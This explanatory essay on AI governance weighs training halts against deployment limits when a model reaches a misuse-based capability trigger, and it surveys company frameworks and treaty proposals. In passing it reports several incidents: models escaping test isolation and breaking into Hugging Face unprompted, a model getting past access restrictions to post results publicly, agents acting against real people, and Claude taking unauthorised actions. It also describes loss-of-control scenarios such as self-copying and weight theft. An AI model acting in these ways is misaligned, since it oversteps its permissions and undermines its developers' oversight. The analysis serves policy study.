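# Why misuse-based capability triggers may call for deployment limits rather than training halts

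## What are capability triggers, training halts and deployment limits?

Many proposals for governing advanced AI name a dangerous ability and set out in advance what must happen once a model has it. The usual example is the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The response could be a training halt, which stops the training of models, or a deployment limit, which restricts their release.

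Whether to halt training or limit deployment depends a good deal on when the danger from a model arises and who causes it. It therefore helps to follow one model from its first training run until anyone can download it.

### The life of a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). During pretraining, the model has no users and takes no actions in the world, so outsiders are at risk mainly if someone steals the weights.

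In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, such as writing a program that passes certain checks, and rewards successful attempts. Many of these tasks now involve tools, so the model runs code or looks things up before it is finished. This creates a risk for the owners of any computers it can reach, first the developer and then strangers if the isolation fails. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives OpenAI's reasons for particular care at this stage. The model has not yet gone through the safety training and reviews required for release, and training involves huge numbers of operations that no one checks individually.

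Testers then check the model for dangerous abilities, often with its safeguards turned down so that they can see all it can do. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. In a cyber test, testers also ask the model to attack something, so a failure of isolation can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. In August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents, models that plan and use tools with little supervision, had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls, and by the start of October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

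In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use a model before it is released to outsiders, or without it ever being released. 日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model at this stage can access the internet and the company's chat channels, source code and infrastructure. An employee could misuse the model, though employees are few and the company knows who they are. The model itself could also misbehave and damage the developer's systems and anything connected to them. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

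Releasing a model through the company's servers gives many more people access to it, and some of them will want to do harm, which could affect anyone. But users only send requests and receive answers. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse a request, monitor an account or withdraw the model. A rival can get around these controls more slowly by collecting the answers and training another model on them (distillation), and the original developer has no say over that copy.

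The last stage, which many models never reach, is the release of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks then cross borders and nobody can recall the weights.

### Misuse and loss of control

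*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, separates the main dangers by who intends the harm. In misuse, the user deliberately gets the model to do damage that its developer did not want, as when a hacker uses a model to attack a water company's computers. In what the paper calls misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper separates the two because measures against bad people differ a great deal from measures against a badly behaved AI.

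Loss of control is the extreme case of the second danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers its developer does not know about and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.

Real cases can be much milder. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that had been told to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. This could fairly be called confusion over instructions, and a post about training a small language model is close to harmless, but no malicious user was involved.

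These two dangers lead to two kinds of capability trigger. A capability trigger is a stated ability that sets off an agreed response once a model shows it or testers can no longer rule it out. A misuse trigger is based on what people could do with the model, and a loss-of-control trigger is based on what the model could do without human instructions or against them.

Some abilities belong under both headings, and finding flaws in software is the clearest example. Defenders use it to fix those flaws, while criminals use it to break into systems. A person is in charge in both cases, and the criminal's use is plain misuse. But in July 2026, during internal tests of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's own models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic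 governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The skill that makes a model useful to a criminal had also let these models out of their test environment. So when a proposal refers to "cyber capability", the kind of trigger it contains depends on what the drafters were afraid of.

### How a trigger works

A capability trigger needs an ability, a test for it, a decision and a response. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published a primer on such rules, which it called if-then commitments. The primer works through a weapons example in detail.

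The ability in that example is advising a would-be attacker well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. "Substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

The ideal test would recruit people like that, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and compare the groups' success rates. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much using the model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with other available means. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean making and releasing real weapons. Testers can approximate it with harmless substitutes for the hardest laboratory steps, but that is expensive and takes months. When the primer appeared, the most common tests were far simpler, such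 as sets of biology and chemistry questions.

A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be useful. Scores can also be too low because the model needed different prompts, more tools or a little extra training, or too high because it had seen similar questions before. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the response starts when tests show that a model is close to having the ability. It also concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule an ability out completely.

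Deciding whether a model has reached a trigger takes judgment. By early 2026, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons, though they had not shown that the models could (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). OpenAI made a similar decision about its model Astra. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may" meet Critical, the highest cyber threshold in its safety policy, and it tightened its controls on that basis.

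People can also disagree about whether something that has already happened meets a threshold. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold works. Another person Fortune interviewed thought the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw. OpenAI settles such questions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

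In Carnegie's example, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it, so, according to the primer, it would probably have to pause development as the warning signs appear. So even a rule about weapons can lead to a halt if the limits are not ready in time.

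*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold that regulators and companies use. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. US aviation rules, for example, cap the chance of certain catastrophic failures at one in a billion per flight hour. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used in training, which developers know early but which tracks danger only loosely. The paper recommends that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable, and use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

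### What "halt" can mean

A training halt is a stop to training runs that would make models more capable. A developer can stop the current run, which leaves it with a partly trained model, or finish that run and not start the next one. A developer can do either alone, but a halt by all developers requires an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps to it.

OpenAI tried several kinds of halt in the summer and autumn of 2026. Straight after the July break-in, it stopped some research in which its strongest models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. This halt applied to running models, whether or not they were in training. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports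 that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. Newspapers can call each of these a pause, but they all happened at one company, and none resembles an indefinite worldwide stop.

A developer can also keep training under conditions, such as cutting the training computers off from the internet and monitoring what the model does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out this approach for research models. In August the company said that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that cannot meet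 such a condition has to halt training.

### Deployment limits and the security of weights

A deployment limit is any restriction on who may use a trained model, for what, or in what form. From mildest to strictest, a developer can:

1. offer the model to everyone through its own servers and keep the weights back;
2. train the model to refuse requests on certain subjects, and add filters that catch what the refusals miss;
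3. monitor accounts, and suspend or ban users who seem to be after something dangerous;
4. open the dangerous ability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called vetted access, while everyone else gets the model without that ability;
5. give the whole model to vetted users only;
6. not release the model at all, and perhaps restrict its use by staff as well.

Developers usually combine the first four. OpenAI, for example, has general safeguards for all users and also runs two programmes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for the life sciences.

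Keeping the weights safe from theft is a third remedy, separate from training halts and deployment limits. The measures listed above work on people who have to go through the developer. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines without monitoring and train away its refusals. A training halt does not help much either, because a finished model's weights can be stolen whether or not the next run begins. Shah and colleagues also distinguish stopping bad actors who use the intended interface from stopping those who steal the system. To prevent theft, they suggest reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own and having researchers do their ordinary work through hardened interfaces. Strong security is demanding because it takes many practices at once, and the Carnegie Endowment primer warns that one weak link can undo much of it.

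Weight security is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, and isolation during training and testing is meant to stop the model from escaping. Both can fail together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious outsider to help steal its weights. In such a case, they would start by combining the measures against both dangers.

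## Which triggers have been proposed, and what response does each set off?

The case against training halts assumes that existing proposals mostly use misuse-based triggers and require developers to stop training once a model reaches one. Readers can check both assumptions against the proposals, which include lists of forbidden abilities, treaty drafts and company policies.

### Red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on five red lines, which are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Two deal with attacks on people. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The other three deal with the system's own conduct. It should not copy or improve itself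 without human approval and help, seek undue power, or mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. Most of the list is therefore about loss of control, and the cyber line is partly about it too, since it covers attacks that a system carries out by itself.

A developer could respect the weapons line by keeping dangerous help from users, because that line is about how much a system adds to people's abilities. The cyber line is stricter, because a model can be capable of carrying out an attack even if no user has access to it. Read literally, that line would require developers not to train such a model, or to remove the ability afterward. But the scientists did not say that crossing either line should trigger a halt. They asked for rules that would keep both developed and deployed systems from crossing the lines, and for governments to register models and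 training runs above certain sizes or levels of ability.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people, is even less specific. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and enforce them, but lets them choose the lines. The organisers' examples include forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, and forbidden behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. The call does not specify whether a breach should stop a training run, a product or a particular use.

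### Treaties that start from computing power

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a compute threshold and regulate any model above it. Compute, which is easier to measure than ability, is counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ FLOP in one draft treaty to 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher, in the plan of the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act also presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP.

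Regulators like compute thresholds because they can count chips and track their location. But they can't tell from the size of a training run which danger to expect, since a run of a given size can produce a model that is good at biology, at deceiving its testers, at both or at neither. Whether these treaties contain misuse triggers therefore depends on what happens after a run crosses the threshold.

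In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, crossing the compute threshold triggers an inspection. Public AI safety institutes test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, while other auditors examine the developer's security and management. The institutes have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they decide that the risk is unacceptable, the member states must make sure that the model's development is paused.

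Under this proposal, a misuse finding can lead to a training halt. An institute could stop a model before it has any users because of what future users might do with it. The condition for stopping is unacceptable risk, however, and a dangerous ability alone may not meet it. The institutes may ask for a safety case, a structured argument that takes the developer's protections into account, so a developer with strong safeguards could presumably get permission to continue. The proposal lists no response to unacceptable risk milder than a pause in development, even though an institute might accept further training and be worried only about public release.

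The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that works to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans, relies much more heavily on compute. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. The halt might last for decades. MIRI counts misuse among the dangers, but it is especially concerned about AI that does not share human interests.

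MIRI's draft agreement would stop all work that advances general AI abilities, without waiting for a model to show a dangerous one. MIRI thinks there is probably a point after which people could no longer correct a failure, and nobody knows where that point is. Capability findings matter only for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers would have to report in advance and inspectors could pause if they saw worrying abilities or behaviour. The draft does not define "worrying", so skill with weapons could count. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, test results make no difference, so an argument about misuse triggers hardly applies to this proposal.

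Coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, comes closest to requiring a halt whenever a model reaches a given capability. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. Lists of dangerous capabilities usually include cyberattacks and acquiring weapons alongside deception and self-copying, so a misuse capability found at one company could interrupt training at several. Even this pause is temporary, because work resumes once the developers have analysed the capability and put adequate precautions in place.

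Any such rule also has to settle who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues review differing views on this. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify stepping in, such as a randomised trial of a model's uplift for biological weapons, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to give positive evidence that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for biology, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's.

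### Protections first, and a pause if they are missing

Company policies mostly follow the if-then pattern in Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer. When a model reaches the trigger capability, the developer needs to have protections in place, and it pauses only if they are not ready.

The difference from a simple halt is easy to write down. Let C mean that a model has reached the capability, and let M mean that the required protections are in place. Then the two rules are:

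- simple halt: if C, stop;
- if-then commitment: if C and not M, stop.

Suppose two companies have models that give equally good advice on weapons. One has filters that determined users cannot get past and very strong security for its weights, while the other has neither. The first rule stops both companies, while the second stops only the one without these safeguards, and only until it puts them in place.

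In Karnofsky's weapons example, the required safeguards (M) cover both limits on use and the security of the weights. If only the limits on use are weak, the developer can address the problem by not releasing the model, and training can continue. Weak security would force the developer to stop before finishing the model, so a halt in this scheme mainly guards against theft.

Google DeepMind made nearly the same division in its first framework, from 2024. One of its triggers was a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. As quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company promised that if a model reached the warning level before its protections were ready, it would pause further deployment or development or add other measures, such as more precise tests. The framework aimed to prevent any model from reaching a critical level without suitable security,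 or being deployed at that level without suitable limits on its use. But it let the company choose the protections for each capability case by case, and the option of adding other measures gave the company broad room to avoid a pause.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision put more weight on review before launch. When a model reaches a critical level, the company examines the safety case before releasing the model externally. The revision extended this review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A weapons capability therefore mainly triggers a check at release, while a capability that could be dangerous inside the company triggers one earlier.

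At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a more general version of the if-then rule. Each agreed to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and not to start or continue developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the remaining risk below them. The commitments therefore include a halt to development, but they don't specify which capabilities would trigger it.

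### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the grade was high or below. For biological and similar weapons, a model counted as critical if, for example, it helped anyone create a known threat. This misuse trigger could therefore halt training, although good enough safeguards could lower the grade and lift the halt.

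OpenAI simplified its triggers in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented routes. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

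OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, call for different responses to the same kind of danger. A model that helps amateurs with a known biological weapon can be rated High, and the remedy then applies at release. If the model can help experts create a dangerous new one, it can be rated Critical, and the remedy extends to training, which halts until OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. When OpenAI first rated a model Critical, in September 2026, it announced stronger safeguards for the model's release, according to its *Path to Astra*.

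The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism of the 2025 version. It welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because "sufficiently minimise" could mean one successful attack in a thousand or one in a million, and OpenAI both chooses the standard and decides whether it has met it. These rules may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

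### How Anthropic made and dropped a promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. ASL-3, the third level, was largely a response to misuse, especially with biological weapons. It called for strong measures against harmful use and enough security that attackers other than states would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever it could build models that it could not yet adequately protect.

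Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next. If the protections were not ready when a warning came, Anthropic would pause training and deployment of that model.

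The halt was a fallback that Anthropic never had to use for the biological trigger. The company instead switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and later judged that these had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

Then, on February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the general promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, confirms that the commitment to pause had been part of the policy from the start. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

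1. Capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood favoured competitiveness over safety rules.
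3. One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

The argument behind these is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

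*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, predicted that some people would be upset to see Anthropic move away from "hard commitments". It pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and a company that can rewrite the promise before then has not bound itself to much. Karnofsky himself had warned in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

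Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two weapons thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic responds to the first with filters, vetted access, monitoring for ways around the safeguards, and security. For the second, it extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. Anthropic does not promise to stop training at either threshold.

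Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend on a different threshold, automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, as long as AI doing the research is plausibly the cause and the pace seems likely to increase further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, or about 81-fold (9 × 9). The danger is partly misuse by powerful states or insiders and partly loss of control.

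Crossing this threshold does not bring a delay by itself. Anthropic promises to hold back development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained;
- it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

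That leaves out the case in which rivals are close behind and careless, when pausing alone would hurt the developer most and the danger to everyone else may be greatest. Anthropic has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it has not promised to pause in this case.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and the data behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest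 released model probably did not meet that threshold. Under the written policy, whether the declaration obliges Anthropic to delay anything depends on its rivals.

### Which documents tie misuse to a halt

The table sets the proposals side by side. "Both" means that the triggers cover misuse and loss of control.

| Document | Trigger | Danger feared | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement (2024) | Help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, deception | Both | Rules to keep systems from crossing the lines, and registration of large models and runs; no stated halt |
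| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Left to governments | Both | An enforced international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Failed tests for dangerous capabilities | Both | The developer and its rivals pause related work until precautions are in place |
| Conditional AI safety treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | Compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Both | Pause in the model's development |
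| Draft agreement, MIRI | More than 10²⁴ FLOP, or worrying signs in smaller runs | Both, mainly loss of control | Ban on the large runs; pause orders for the smaller ones |
| If-then example, Carnegie Endowment | Effective advice on making weapons | Misuse | Limits on use and secure weights; a probable pause if these are missing |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Both | Protections; no development or deployment if they cannot reduce the risk enough |
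| Google DeepMind's framework (2024, revised 2025) | Critical levels of capability | Both | Security and a review before release; the 2024 text also allowed for a hold on development |
| High level, OpenAI | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Both | Safeguards before deployment |
| Critical level, OpenAI | Could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Both | Safeguards during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
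| Weapons thresholds, Anthropic | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons | Misuse | Safeguards and security; no promised halt |
| Research threshold, Anthropic | AI that replaces researchers or doubles the rate of progress | Both | Stronger protections; a delay only in the two situations above |

Misuse triggers are common, and weapons are the standard example, but nearly every document in the table also covers loss of control. Three documents allow a misuse finding to stop training: the conditional treaty, coordinated pausing and OpenAI's Critical level. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy did so in a weaker sense, since missing protections could lead to a pause, and the Seoul commitments still contain such a fallback. None of these documents requires a permanent stop simply because a model can help with weapons. Only MIRI proposes a halt lasting decades, and its trigger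 is the size of a training run.

Few proposals, then, match the rule that training must halt whenever a model reaches a given capability. An objection to that rule has more force against proposals that give inspectors no option between approving a model and stopping its development, and against readers who take every red line for a call to stop training. Most company rules already respond to a weapons capability with safeguards, so the objection largely describes what the companies have chosen to do. Their choice does not show that the objection is right, since they have an obvious interest in limits that let them keep training.

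Anthropic's pauses in 2026 fit the same division fairly well. It paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), when the worry was the model's own conduct. At the end of November it limited deployment by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

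But in its October roadmap, the company now suggests that policies against dangerous deployment may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Those limits would slow development because of how fast AI might advance, whether or not anyone had misused it.

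## Why would a misuse trigger point to limits on use?

Legal limits on how fast AI improves, like the ones Amodei wants, make sense if the danger lies in that speed. But the danger from a model that can help make a weapon depends on somebody wanting the weapon, getting access to the model and getting its help. A developer can interfere with that without stopping its research.

### The argument step by step

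1. A person can misuse a model only if four conditions hold together: the model has the ability, the person intends harm, the person has access, and the safeguards fail.
2. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the harm.
3. A deployment limit takes access away from most people or makes the safeguards harder to get past, and it leaves the model available for other uses.
4. A model that meets a misuse trigger already exists, and halting the next training run changes none of the four conditions for it.
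5. So people can misuse that model unless someone limits its use, whether or not training stops.
6. Once limits have made the risk of misuse low enough, a halt adds little protection against it and gives up whatever good the further training would have done.

Conclusion: the response to a misuse trigger should start with deployment limits, and a training halt needs some further reason.

Halts may still be needed, for instance if limits are too weak or a thief could take the weights. Most companies keep both options open. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR of twelve published safety policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

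Misuse requires all four conditions almost by definition. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes accidents and incompetence. But some conditions are much easier to change than others. A developer can do little about what people want. It could try to remove the ability from the trained model, but according to Shah and colleagues nobody has yet found a good way to do this, and it might damage good uses too. That leaves access and safeguards, which deployment limits target.

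A halt prevents the ability only in models that don't exist yet. The model that set off the trigger stays as capable as it was, with the same users. The exception is a trigger with a buffer, as the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests. Stopping the run when such a trigger goes off can keep the ability from appearing, which removes one of the four conditions. But the halt has to come early, and several developers have already released models that may be past that point.

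People outside the AI companies can also prevent the harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages: someone gets the means to do harm, the harm spreads, and society responds. Filters and vetted access act on the first stage, and so do controls on the chemicals an attacker would need. Removing fake images from social media acts on the second stage, and prosecution acts on the third.

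Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills at least 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers also kept the weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

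So the experts thought that measures of this kind could undo about nine-tenths of the increase without stopping any training. This forecast covers a package of measures, and DNA screening may account for much of the reduction. The same experts underestimated AI progress. Most participants expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

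### Loss of control needs no outside user

Loss of control has its own set of conditions, and the differences explain why a limit on release works less well against it.

| What has to be present | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | The model can do serious damage or help someone do it | The model can do serious damage by itself |
| A source of the harmful act | A user who intends harm | The model, because it has the wrong aims or misreads its instructions |
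| Reach | The user can send requests to the model or has a copy of it | The model has tools, permissions or a network connection |
| A failed protection | Refusals, filters or account monitoring | Isolation, monitoring of the model or the means to shut it down |

Everything in the right-hand column can happen even if a model has no customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so withholding them from the public would not have prevented the break-in.

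Some limits do help, but they have to restrict what the model itself can do. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on the setting in which people use a system, the resources it has for affecting the world, and what it is allowed to do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly suggests that conflicts between smaller powers could raise the risk by leading people to deploy poorly controlled systems, or to give them risky powers, where humans can't easily notice and correct mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers treat a possibly misaligned model like an employee they don't trust, with restricted access and close monitoring.

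So a loss-of-control trigger doesn't automatically call for a halt either. But this kind of harm can begin during training, because the model may already be running code and using tools, and stopping the run removes that opportunity. Outsiders can't misuse a model during the training run unless someone steals it.

### A worked example

The expected number of extra attacks in a year is roughly:

extra attacks = users × share with intent × share getting past safeguards × uplift

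Uplift here means the rise in one would-be attacker's chance of success. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 10 million people use a model, one in a million of them intends an attack each year, and the model's help raises such a person's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Without safeguards, all ten would-be attackers get that help, and the expected number of extra successful attacks is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If only 10 percent of them get past the safeguards, the expected number falls to 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years.

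Now suppose the developer opens the model only to 10,000 vetted users, with no other safeguards, and the same share of users have bad intent. The expected number of attackers is then 0.01, and the expected number of extra attacks is 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the developer instead leaves the model open to everyone and halts its next training run, the expected number of extra attacks stays at 0.2 a year.

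These numbers mean little without an estimate of the damage each attack does. Anterola and colleagues use $4 million as the cost of a successful ransomware attack on a large company. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker's virus. The table applies both damage estimates to the same attack rates and counts a biological attack as successful only if it starts an epidemic.

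| Situation | Extra attacks a year | Expected cost at $4 million each | Expected deaths at 2.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, no safeguards | 0.2 | $800,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 million users, 10% get past safeguards | 0.02 | $80,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 vetted users, no safeguards | 0.0002 | $800 | 500 |
| Next run halted, no limits on the existing model | 0.2 | $800,000 | 500,000 |

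The options rank the same in both columns, but the epidemic calls for much stricter limits. Ordinary filters look good enough for the ransomware attack, and a developer might reasonably ask whether they are worth the trouble. For the epidemic, the same filters leave an expected 50,000 deaths a year, which no one should accept, and even vetted access leaves 500.

The example's assumption that one in a million people would attempt misuse is probably too high for biological attacks and far too low for cybercrime. In Righetti's baseline, between 0.01 and 0.3 of every million people with the skill to make a virus would try to do so in a given year. Using those shares in the example lowers the unprotected figure from 0.2 to between 0.002 and 0.06. However, Righetti also assumes that some groups would try about twice as often once AI had made success more likely.

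The formula also treats uplift only as a better chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that AI can also raise the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they do, and that no single factor dominates. The formula therefore probably understates the risk for cyber.

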